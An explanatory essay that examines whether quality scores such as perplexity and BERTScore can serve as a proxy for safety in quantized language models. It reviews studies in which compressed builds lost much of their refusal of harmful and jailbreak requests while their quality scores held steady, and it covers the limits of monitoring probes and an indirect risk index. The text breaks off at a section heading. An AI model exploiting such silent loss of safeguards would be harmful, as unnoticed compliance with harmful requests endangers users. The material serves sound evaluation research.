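# Perplexity and benchmark accuracy as monitors of safety in modified language models

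## Quality metrics, safety tests and modified models

Large language models rarely reach users exactly as their developers tested them. A company may compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, train it further on its own documents, or replace it with an updated version. Each resulting version, or *build*, has different weights from the original and can behave differently, so the team responsible has to decide how much of the original testing to repeat.

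That testing covers quality and safety. A *quality metric* measures how well a model predicts text or performs tasks. *Safety behaviour* is what a model does when harm is possible, such as refusing a request for bomb-making instructions or avoiding a stereotyped answer. Standard software can quickly remeasure quality automatically, but a safety test needs written replies to a long list of harmful prompts and a human or automated judge to assess them. A team can save time by measuring only quality and approving the build if its score stays within a set margin of the original's. This rule, called a *quality gate*, uses quality as a *proxy* for safety, meaning a quantity that a team measures in place of the one that matters. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, calls this a tempting shortcut, and found compressed models that refused far fewer harmful requests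 while their quality scores held steady.

Regulation mostly leaves the choice of tests to the team modifying the model. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the European Union's AI Act only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Compression normally uses a tiny fraction of that.

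Developers of the most advanced models can sign a stricter Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter (July 2025) appears in *AI Act Documents*. Signatories may skip some evaluations, including those by outside experts, for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. One condition is that, apart from minor increases, the new model's capability benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, on the reasoning that a less capable model can do less damage. This is the opposite of a quality gate, which sets a minimum score. A compressed copy would usually meet the condition, but that is no evidence that it still refuses harmful requests. A separate condition requires that there be no known differences in the model's propensities or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk, and no other reasonable grounds for concern. A team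 that never reran its refusal test may know of no such differences because it has not checked for them.

### Measuring quality

Perplexity is the usual measure of text prediction. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company that hosts many of the openly available models, defines it for a text of t tokens as

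PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability that a model gives to each actual token in a text. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction.

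Perplexity depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare. A model can also take in only a limited stretch of text at once, so the tester has to cut a long text into windows. For the older model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Hugging Face reports a perplexity of 19.44 when the windows do not overlap and 16.44 when they overlap by half. The model is the same, but the second figure is 15 percent better because each prediction has more preceding text to draw on. The useful number for a modified model is therefore the *perplexity ratio*, which is its perplexity divided by the original's on the same text and by the same procedure. A ratio of 1.00 means no change in perplexity. The ratio is still an average over the test text, and WikiText-2 contains no replies to harmful requests, so a ratio of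 1.00 there does not show that the model still handles such requests the same way.

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a benchmark of 7,787 school science questions for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Most questions have four options. A typical one asks which property of a mineral a person can tell by sight: luster, mass, weight or hardness. The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs, one based on text search and the other on word association, both got wrong. The remaining 5,197 questions form the Easy Set. A model earns one point for a correct answer, or 1/k if it selects k tied answers that include the correct one, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

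Testers often score a language model on this test without having it write anything. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes how this works for ARC-Easy. The tester supplies the question, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of each option, and counts the highest-scoring option as the answer. This sum penalizes long options, because every extra token adds another negative number, so the tester also divides by the number of tokens and reports both accuracies. Two ARC scores for one model can come from quite different procedures, because other testers let the model reason in writing first and then extract its final choice from the text, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

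*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent. A model tested this way on ARC or MMLU cannot refuse, because the score depends only on how it ranks the answer options.

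Some studies instead score written output against a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore matches words using numerical representations of their meaning, so a paraphrase can also score well. Kadadekar uses both metrics and a coherence score based on similar representations of whole sentences.

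### Measuring safety

A refusal test gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and the *refusal rate* is the share it declines. Kadadekar draws the requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions, and has a second language model, the *judge*, label each reply as refusal or compliance. Searching the replies for stock phrases of apology takes less compute, but it can miss a refusal in unusual words or count a reply as a refusal when it apologises and then complies.

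Refusal is only part of safety behaviour. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. BBQ uses questions about people from different social groups to test whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes. Jailbreak tests present harmful requests in wording designed to get round a refusal.

The refusal rate can also stay the same while responses to individual prompts change. Suppose the original and the new build each refuse 90 of 100 prompts, but the new build answers five that the original refused and refuses five that the original answered. The *net shift* is zero, but the *label churn*, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is 10 percent.

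### Ways of modifying a model

A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, billions of numbers that commonly take up 16 bits each. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model shrink from about 14 gigabytes to about 4, but each weight can take only 16 values. The software typically divides the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale, and rounds each weight to the nearest available value.

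The common formats differ in how they handle the rounding:

- **GGUF** is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. It comes in levels whose names give the approximate number of bits: Q8_0 stays close to the original, Q4_K_M is a popular compromise, and Q2_K is severe.
- **GPTQ** works through a layer of the model in steps. After rounding some weights it adjusts those it has yet to round, so that the layer's output on a sample of text stays close to what it was.
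- **AWQ** uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the strongest signals, and scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision.
- **NF4** needs no sample text. It places its 16 values closer together near zero, where most trained weights lie.

Quantization can also compress the attention cache, the working memory in which a model keeps the text so far, without changing the weights. *Pruning* zeroes the weights that seem to matter least or removes whole components. *Low-rank compression* replaces a large table of weights with two thin ones whose product approximates the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two 4,096 by 512 tables hold 4.2 million in total.

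*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new examples, usually to teach it a task or a style. It is meant to change the model's behaviour, but it may also change behaviour that nobody intended to alter.

### Correlation, and what a proxy needs beyond it

The natural way to ask whether quality tracks safety is to make several builds, measure both on each, and compute the correlation. In the notation of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where M is the measure and G the goal, it is

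r = Cov(M, G) / √( Var(M) · Var(G) )

The covariance in the numerator is positive when M and G tend to be above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing by the standard deviations of M and G keeps r between −1 and +1.

Suppose a team makes four builds of each of two models, with these results:

| Rise in perplexity | 0% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
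| Model A, refusal rate | 95% | 94% | 90% | 65% |
| Model B, refusal rate | 95% | 70% | 96% | 94% |

In model A, refusal falls by exactly one point for every percent increase in perplexity, so r = −1. In model B, r is about +0.33, which taken at face value means that refusal improves slightly as perplexity rises. Model B's second build is more important, because its refusal rate falls by 25 points while its perplexity barely changes. A *hidden-danger build* is one whose quality is stable or improved while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points.

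Pooling all eight builds gives r of about −0.37, which describes neither model. The *within-model correlation*, computed across several builds of one model, is therefore the better guide, but it needs more than a few builds. With only four builds and two independent, normally distributed quantities, every value of r between −1 and +1 is equally likely, so one such set in ten will show a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative.

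Suppose a quality gate, applied to the same figures, accepts any build whose perplexity has risen by 5 percent or less. For model A the gate works well: it passes the builds that refuse 95, 94 and 90 percent of harmful requests and stops the one that refuses 65 percent. A team that checked the gate only on model A would have good reason to trust it. For model B, however, it passes the build that refuses 70 percent and stops a build that refuses 94 percent.

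Kadadekar therefore requires more than a correlation between a proxy and safety. The relationship must hold across model families and quantization methods, because a gate is only useful for builds that nobody has safety-tested yet. If better quality goes with more refusal in one model and less in another, a team can't tell what the score implies for a third. The gate must also reject builds whose safety has deteriorated even though their quality looks acceptable. Checking this requires a count of the unsafe builds that the gate approves, which r does not provide. Twenty builds that follow the trend can produce a strong correlation even if a twenty-first, the kind the gate is meant to catch, has lost most of its refusals with no change in perplexity.

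### Goodhart's law

A proxy may stop working once people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

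Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use a narrower definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This excludes a proxy that never tracked its goal. In their basic model, a regulator cannot act on the goal G directly, so it accepts every state of a system whose metric M reaches some threshold c. A quality gate similarly accepts every build whose metric reaches a threshold. They distinguish four variants of the effect.

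In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting candidates with high proxy scores favours those that do well on the goal, but also those with favourable noise, so the selected candidates turn out worse on the goal than their scores suggest. This happens with any inexact proxy. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate 10 points above average on the proxy will on average be only 5 points above average on the goal.

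The *extremal* variant arises when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship does not hold. The relationship may have been a simplification that fitted ordinary cases well enough, or a different process may operate at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings stop tracking wind damage in the storms where they matter most.

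*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, whereas the regressional and extremal variants require only a choice among existing candidates. Someone changes the proxy, or whatever connects it to the goal, in a way that breaks the link between them. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades changes the measure without adding any learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are often long, but optimizing against a scoring model that has learned to favor length produces longer answers that are no better.

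In the *adversarial* variant, a second party with its own aims knows the metric and tries to exploit it. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The harm from selecting on a measure depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the case M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. When goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates fades extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, because the goal keeps rising. If very large discrepancies are common enough, raising the measure past some point may do nothing for the goal (weak Goodhart) or damage it (strong Goodhart). For such cases,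 El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be. With an overall correlation of 0.9, picking anything narrower than about the top half of candidates can already be counterproductive, and picking the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

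## Quality scores and refusal in 51 versions of six models

Kadadekar tested the quality gate by measuring quality and safety on the same 51 versions of six small open models. The models are Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's Phi-2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The largest has 7.6 billion parameters, so people can run all six on their own machines. They are far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

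Forty of the versions are in the GGUF format, at levels from 16-bit through Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S down to Q2_K. The other eleven are 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Phi-2 has no AWQ build because the conversion software could not handle its architecture. Kadadekar compares each modified build with the 16-bit version of the same model, except for the two 7B models, which had no 16-bit GGUF version available and use Q8_0 as their reference. This gives six reference versions and 45 modified builds.

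Much of the detail needed to evaluate the study comes from Banterhearts, the research project that collected the data. Its *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) gives the changes in quality and refusal for most individual builds, and its *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) describes the safety tests.

### What each build had to do

The quality test had 735 prompts per build, covering summarization, question answering, code, creative writing and classification, plus questions from MMLU and ARC. Kadadekar scored the output with BERTScore, ROUGE-L and the coherence measure. The safety test had 468 prompts: 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions from TruthfulQA and 198 from BBQ. The refusal rate covers the 220 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts, so a build that lost 10 points complied with 22 more of them than its reference did.

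Kadadekar used ARC and MMLU only as a separate check on capability, left them out of the safety scores, and published no comparison of either with refusal. The metrics did not include perplexity. The study therefore tests a gate based on BERTScore and similar measures, but does not directly test one based on ARC accuracy. Banterhearts mentions one relevant build from earlier work, Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K, which lost 48 points on ARC and 35 on MMLU. Its BERTScore also fell by 14 points and its refusal rate by 50, so a gate based on any of these metrics would have rejected it.

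### The hidden-danger builds

Kadadekar classes a build as a hidden danger if refusal falls by 10 points or more while quality falls by no more than 2. (A point of BERTScore is a hundredth of its 0-to-1 scale.) A near case has the same threshold for refusal, but its quality may fall by up to 5 points. Nine builds were hidden dangers and one was a near case. The table gives Kadadekar's figures for these ten builds, and the last column adds the judge-based changes that Banterhearts lists.

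| Model | Format | BERTScore change | Refusal change, keywords | Refusal change, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
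| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The worst result is in the first row, where the original Llama-3.2-1B refused 206 of the 220 prompts and its GPTQ build refused 56. The GPTQ build also scored 8.5 points higher on BERTScore and 27 points higher on ROUGE-L, so a team looking only at these quality scores would have taken it for an improvement.

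Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, although these two formats account for only eleven of the 45. By Kadadekar's count, none of the nine is a GGUF build at Q4_K_M or above. However, one such build, Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M, lost exactly 10.0 points of refusal while its BERTScore fell by 0.9. That meets the published definition, but the build is missing from the table. Banterhearts uses a rule of *more than* 10 points, which would explain the omission. The judge detected no loss of refusal in this build.

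### What a quality gate would have accepted

The table shows the gate's failures but not how often it succeeds. Banterhearts lists the change in BERTScore and refusal for 41 of the 45 modified builds, and Kadadekar's table adds two more, from Mistral-7B. Fifteen of these 43 builds lost 10 or more points of refusal. A gate that allows a 2-point fall in BERTScore would accept ten of the fifteen, and one that allows 3 or 5 points would accept eleven. A gate that allows no fall would still accept six.

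The last two builds are the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about 14 and 19 points of refusal. Neither source prints their BERTScores. Both must have fallen by more than 5 points, however, or Kadadekar's definitions would have put them in the table. Adding them gives this result for all 45 builds and a 2-point gate:

| | Lost 10 or more points of refusal | Lost less, or gained |
|---|---|---|
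| Gate accepts | 10 | 25 |
| Gate rejects | 7 | 3 |

The gate is better than chance. Seven of the ten builds it rejects had lost a lot of refusal, compared with ten of the 35 it accepts. But a team cannot use it as the only safety check, because it misses ten of the seventeen failures, including two of the three worst losses.

These counts use refusal rates from keyword matching. With the judge's labels, fewer of Banterhearts' 41 builds lost 10 or more points, but the gate would still accept five of the seven that did.

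### Six models, six relationships

The builds also show why no single correlation describes the data. Banterhearts computed a within-model correlation between quality and refusal for each model, using the changes from the reference:

| Model | Builds | BERTScore and refusal | Coherence and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | +0.935 | +0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.574 | +0.354 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −0.275 | −0.573 |
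| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | −0.461 | −0.924 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | −0.613 | −0.580 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | −0.694 | +0.730 |

A positive figure means that builds with better quality tend to refuse more, which a quality gate relies on. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gate would have worked. Three of its builds lost 13 to 14 points of BERTScore and 25 to 50 points of refusal. The other five lost less than 3 points of BERTScore and at most about 4 of refusal.

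Phi-2 appears to show the reverse, but almost entirely because of one build. Its GPTQ version gained 3.2 points of BERTScore and lost 55 points of refusal. Without that build, the correlation across the other six is only about −0.23. The same GPTQ build also lost 6 points of coherence, so across all seven builds refusal has a strong negative correlation with BERTScore but a strong positive one with coherence.

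The correlation for Llama-3.2-1B is near zero because two strong, opposite patterns partly cancelled, not because quality and refusal are unrelated. Its AWQ and GPTQ builds gained quality and lost refusal, while its Q2_K build lost both. Without Q2_K, the correlation is about −0.98. Refusal at Q2_K also fell by only 2 points under the judge's labels, compared with 57 by keywords, and with the judge's labels the correlation across all eight builds is about −0.77.

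### The pooled figure and Simpson's paradox

Pooling Banterhearts' 41 builds across models gives a correlation between BERTScore and refusal of +0.122, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kadadekar explains that such a figure can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

An invented example shows the usual mechanism. One model has two builds that score 70 and 72 on quality and refuse 90 and 94 percent of harmful requests. A second model has two builds that score 80 and 82 and refuse 50 and 54 percent. Within each model, the build with the higher quality score refuses more. Across all four builds, however, higher quality goes with much less refusal, because the second model started out with higher quality and fewer refusals.

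Kadadekar calls the six-model result a direct instance of the paradox, but the mechanism is different. Banterhearts correlated changes from each model's own reference, which already removes the differences in starting point. Also removing each model's average gives almost the same figure, +0.152. The pooled number is misleading because the correlation differs in direction between models, so combining them hides both the model where the gate works and the models where it fails.

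The pooled figure also depends heavily on which builds are included. Without the Q2_K builds it falls to −0.195, because several of them lost quality and refusal together. Without Llama-3.2-1B it rises to +0.489, which would pass the usual test of statistical significance. A team that happened to leave out that model could have concluded that BERTScore was a reasonable guide to refusal.

ROUGE-L behaves more consistently. After subtracting each model's average, Banterhearts found a correlation of −0.627 between ROUGE-L and refusal as labelled by the judge, and −0.575 between coherence and refusal. Builds that scored better on these metrics tended to refuse less. If that held generally, requiring a minimum score as a safety check would favor builds that refuse less. But it may not hold generally, because the AWQ and GPTQ builds account for much of the pattern. Those builds also have a separate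 problem, discussed below.

### Why 36 sign splits are weak evidence

Kadadekar's most prominent statistical result is that all 36 pairings of a quality metric with a safety metric "split sign", meaning that the correlation is positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. Pure noise would produce nearly the same result, so this is weak evidence that the relationship between quality and safety differs between models.

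Suppose that quality and safety had nothing to do with each other. Each model's correlation would then be positive or negative with equal probability, like a coin toss. Six coins all land the same way up with probability

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3 percent.

If quality and safety were unrelated in every model, a pairing would still show a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others about 97 percent of the time. About 35 of the 36 pairings would be expected to split this way, and if the pairings were independent, all 36 would split in about one study in three. The pairings are not independent, because they appear to combine three quality metrics with six safety measures, each taken once as a raw score and once as a change from the reference. Subtracting the same reference value from every build of a model does not alter a correlation. This overlap makes it more likely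 still that all 36 would split.

The result counts against the hypothesis that better quality goes strongly with more refusal in every model, because the signs would then all have been positive. But it cannot show whether the models truly differ or whether quality and refusal are unrelated in them.

The individual coefficients are no more reliable, since each is based on only five to eight builds. Of the six for BERTScore, only Qwen2.5-1.5B's is statistically significant. The coefficients also change easily. Banterhearts' table shows BERTScore and refusal positively related in two models and negatively in four, whereas Kadadekar reports three of each. They probably differ because Banterhearts' table leaves out the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the 7B models. Qwen2.5-7B's coefficient is the most likely to have changed sign, because that model's two extra builds declined in both quality and refusal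 rate.

Kadadekar concedes that the statistical power is low and bases the case on the hidden-danger builds. This is the right choice, because a few well-measured counterexamples are enough to show that a gate is unreliable. The argument therefore depends on how well Kadadekar measured those builds.

### How solid the ten builds are

The first difficulty is that the refusal losses in the published table match Banterhearts' keyword column to the second decimal, although Kadadekar describes the judge, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, as the source of the primary safety labels. Quantization changed how the models worded their refusals, which makes keyword labels less reliable. The loss for the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B is 68 points by keywords and 44 by the judge, and for Phi-2 it is 55 and 28. Both losses are still very large by the judge's labels. But for the two hidden-danger GGUF builds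 and the near case, the judge's figures are 3.6, 3.6 and 8.4 points, all below the 10-point threshold.

Keyword matching may also understate the loss of refusals. Kadadekar gives the largest judge-based change as 56.8 points for any AWQ build and 51.4 for any GPTQ build, both larger than every figure in Banterhearts' list. These changes presumably belong to 7B builds that the list omits, and Banterhearts names Mistral-7B as one of the models behind them. Keyword matching counted only 24 percent of the reference Mistral's replies as refusals, compared with 91 percent for the judge, so the keyword-based rate could not have fallen by 57 points. The true losses in the two Mistral-7B builds in the table could therefore be much larger than 12 and 16 points.

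Kadadekar had a second, stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9 percent of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category. This is good evidence that the two judges label replies similarly, but weaker support for the table, because the first judge's labels show a loss of less than 10 points in three of the ten builds.

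Sampling error is a smaller worry. Banterhearts estimates that its tests can reliably detect a change of 18.3 points or more. Five of the nine hidden-danger builds meet that threshold: the AWQ and GPTQ builds of both Llama models, and the GPTQ build of Phi-2. The judge's listed figures confirm a loss above 10 points for only these five, which makes them the strongest evidence in the study.

The software is a second difficulty for all five. Banterhearts ran the GGUF versions, including the references, in Ollama, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers. Any change from the original in an AWQ or GPTQ build therefore combines the effects of quantization and of switching programs. Small differences in how a program formats a prompt or processes a model can alter the model's replies.

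The quality scores give some reason to take this seriously. AWQ and GPTQ round weights by different methods, yet within each model they moved BERTScore by nearly the same amount: +8.3 and +8.5 points in Llama-3.2-1B, −0.8 and 0.0 in Llama-3.2-3B, −1.5 and −0.3 in Mistral-7B, and −13.7 and −13.0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rounding also rarely improves a model's score by 8 points. A common cause would explain both facts. It could be the software, or it could be that both formats store weights in about 4 bits, slightly fewer than the 4.85 of Q4_K_M.

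A control test would measure how often the unquantized originals refuse when run in Transformers. If they refused as often as they did in Ollama, quantization would be to blame. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) loaded the originals in Transformers only to examine their internal signals, and did not generate replies from them. Without that control, its conclusion that AWQ and GPTQ are "categorically more dangerous" than GGUF goes too far.

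The conclusion about quality gates is less affected. A team that converts a model to AWQ will usually change its software at the same time, and will want to know whether the new system still refuses. If a system that has stopped refusing passes the gate, the gate has failed, whether the conversion or the software change caused the problem.

### Why quality rose

Banterhearts offers an explanation for builds whose quality scores improved as their refusals disappeared. A refusal is short and formulaic, while a build that complies with a harmful request writes a longer, more fluent answer, which scores higher on text metrics. If this explanation is right, the loss of safety caused the better score, and a team should treat any improvement after quantization as a warning.

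The explanation does not fit the experiment. The BERTScore and ROUGE-L figures come from the quality prompts, which are ordinary tasks such as summarizing a text. The harmful requests were in a separate set, as Banterhearts notes among the limits of the design, so complying with a request for bomb-making instructions cannot raise a score for summarization.

The original Llama-3.2-1B might have refused or hedged on some harmless prompts, in which case a build that refused less would have scored better on those too. The published figures do not show whether it did. Differences in software or answer length could also have raised the scores. The rise in quality is unexplained until someone compares the replies, and an improvement is not necessarily a sign of danger.

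### Where the paper and the reports disagree

Kadadekar's paper appeared in June 2026, two months after the two reports on quality and safety, and some definitions had changed by then. The hidden-danger rule stated in Banterhearts allows quality to move by 3 points, while the paper allows a fall of 2. Mistral-7B at Q2_K, the near case, would be a full hidden-danger build under the 3-point rule, but Banterhearts also labels it a near case. The safety report defines a near case differently, as a build that loses between 8 and 10 points of refusal.

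The reports are also inconsistent in places, apparently because the researchers added the 7B builds late and did not update every passage. Banterhearts gives the number of hidden-danger builds as nine in some tables and seven in others, and the number of sign splits as both 36 and 34. The figures for the five strongest builds agree throughout, but anyone who wants to reuse a threshold or a total should go back to the figures for individual builds.

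### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Kadadekar proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which might pick out the builds that need a full safety test if quality scores cannot. It is based on how a model words its refusals and takes less work than a full test. Models tend to refuse in set phrases. The original Llama-3.2-1B, for example, most often begins with "I can't assist with". In the builds that lost the most refusals, the remaining refusals usually had more varied openings and ran longer.

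The index uses four features of a build's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the proportion of openings that are distinct
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly the refusals are spread among them
- the average length in tokens

For each feature, Kadadekar takes the size of the change from the reference, Δf, and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The index is a weighted sum of the four rescaled changes:

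RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ is the rescaled change in a feature and w is its weight, which is proportional to the strength of the correlation between that feature and the loss of refusal across the study. The proportion of distinct openings has the strongest of the three correlations Kadadekar reports, at −0.78. A build scoring below 0.10 counts as low risk, and one scoring 0.40 or above counts as high risk.

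With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all nine hidden-danger builds and the near case for direct safety testing, and put 23 of the 45 modified builds in the low-risk group. In this sample, a team could have skipped about half of its safety tests without missing any of the ten. But with only ten cases, Kadadekar's confidence interval for the true detection rate extends down to 72 percent.

The larger problem is that Kadadekar set the index's weights, scaling and cutoff using the same 45 builds that the index had to classify. To check for overfitting, Kadadekar removed one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scored the missing one. The result was again ten out of ten. This is an easy test, because the features and cutoff stayed fixed and other builds of the same model stayed in the data. Removing all the builds of one model at a time would come closer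 to the real task of judging an untested model. Kadadekar says the index needs recalibrating before anyone uses it elsewhere.

The scores changed even within the project. In April, Banterhearts gave the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B a score of 0.71, and in June Kadadekar gave it 0.43. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.08 in April, in the low-risk range, so a team relying on the index alone would have accepted it even though its refusal rate had fallen 25 points. The study's scoring would not have counted this as a miss, because the Qwen build's quality had also fallen and so it was not classed as hidden-danger. Kadadekar's later version puts every AWQ and GPTQ build above the cutoff.

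Kadadekar compares the index with simpler screens that leave about the same number of builds in the low-risk group. The proportion of distinct openings alone catches nine of the ten, so the other three features add one build. The change in the refusal rate reportedly catches only eight, which is puzzling because a fall in that rate defines these builds. Only 17 of the 45 lost 10 or more points, so a screen that flags the 23 largest losses would include all ten. The comparison must therefore be based on a different measure of refusal from the one in the table.

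The index is also meant to limit how many builds need a refusal test, but calculating it takes most of the work of running one. A team must send harmful requests to both the original and the modified build, collect the replies and identify the refusals. It could then simply count the refusals. The index might still help a team decide which builds need a careful judge or a wider set of safety tests.

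### Four internal probes

Banterhearts also looked for warning signs inside the models, which would need no written replies at all. The researchers examined the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds and the six originals with four probes:

- *First-token entropy* measures how uncertain a model is about the first word of its reply to a harmful request. AWQ raised it in four of five builds and GPTQ lowered it in five of six, though both formats produced hidden-danger builds.
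- *Calibration* here mostly means the probability that the model gives to its most likely first word. It largely repeats the entropy result, because a model that is less uncertain gives its top choice a higher probability.
- *The refusal direction* is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. Quantization barely turned it: the cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.98 in every build, where 1 means an identical direction.
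- *Safety-associated neurons* are the 5 percent whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization disturbed them about 1.4 times as much as other neurons. The effect was very unlikely to be chance, but it appeared in every build, whether hidden-danger or not.

None of the four probes separated hidden-danger builds from the rest, and Banterhearts concludes that such probes cannot distinguish safe quantized models from dangerous ones. The experiment was too small to settle the question. One comparison had eight builds in one group and two in the other, so even a probe that ranked every build perfectly would only just reach statistical significance (p = 0.044).

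The two builds in the smaller group, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, were also poor examples of safety. They had lost 25 and 48 points of refusal, and would have been labeled hidden-danger if their quality had not also collapsed. All eleven quantized builds in the experiment had lost at least 12 points of refusal, as measured by keywords, so the probes had no safe quantized build to recognize. The GGUF builds at Q5_K_M, which kept nearly all their refusals, would have made a better comparison, but Banterhearts had not yet adapted its probes to that format.

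## Perplexity and refusal when the attention cache is compressed

Kadadekar's experiment did not measure perplexity, and a change of software made it hard to attribute the worst losses to quantization. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) avoided both problems in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* by measuring perplexity and refusal in eleven models and varying only the precision of each model's attention cache. Their figures show that the same rise in perplexity can accompany very different losses of refusal, but the large falls in refusal rate all came with a clear rise in perplexity. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that perplexity cannot detect the loss of refusals.

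### What the cache holds

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token. The *key* determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later ones, and the *value* is the information it contributes. The software stores both in the key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for the whole text at every step.

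The cache grows with every token. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization* gives its size as

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Each layer of the model has several heads, which work in parallel, and the cache stores a key and a value for each key-value head. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key and every value is 128 numbers long. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token takes 131,072 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens takes nearly 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights, and each additional conversation of that length that a server handles at the same time takes as much again. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, explain that halving the cache lets the same hardware serve more users or longer texts.

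vLLM is a widely used program for serving models. Its automatic setting keeps the cache in the model's own format, vLLM's documentation says, so an operator has to choose compression. The options include 8-bit formats, and vLLM's *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* tests others that store keys and values in 3 or 4 bits. Some methods instead drop tokens that attract little attention. *AnchorKV* (2026) warns that this can make jailbreaks more effective, because the dropped tokens may be the ones that reveal a request as harmful.

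### How the study measured refusal

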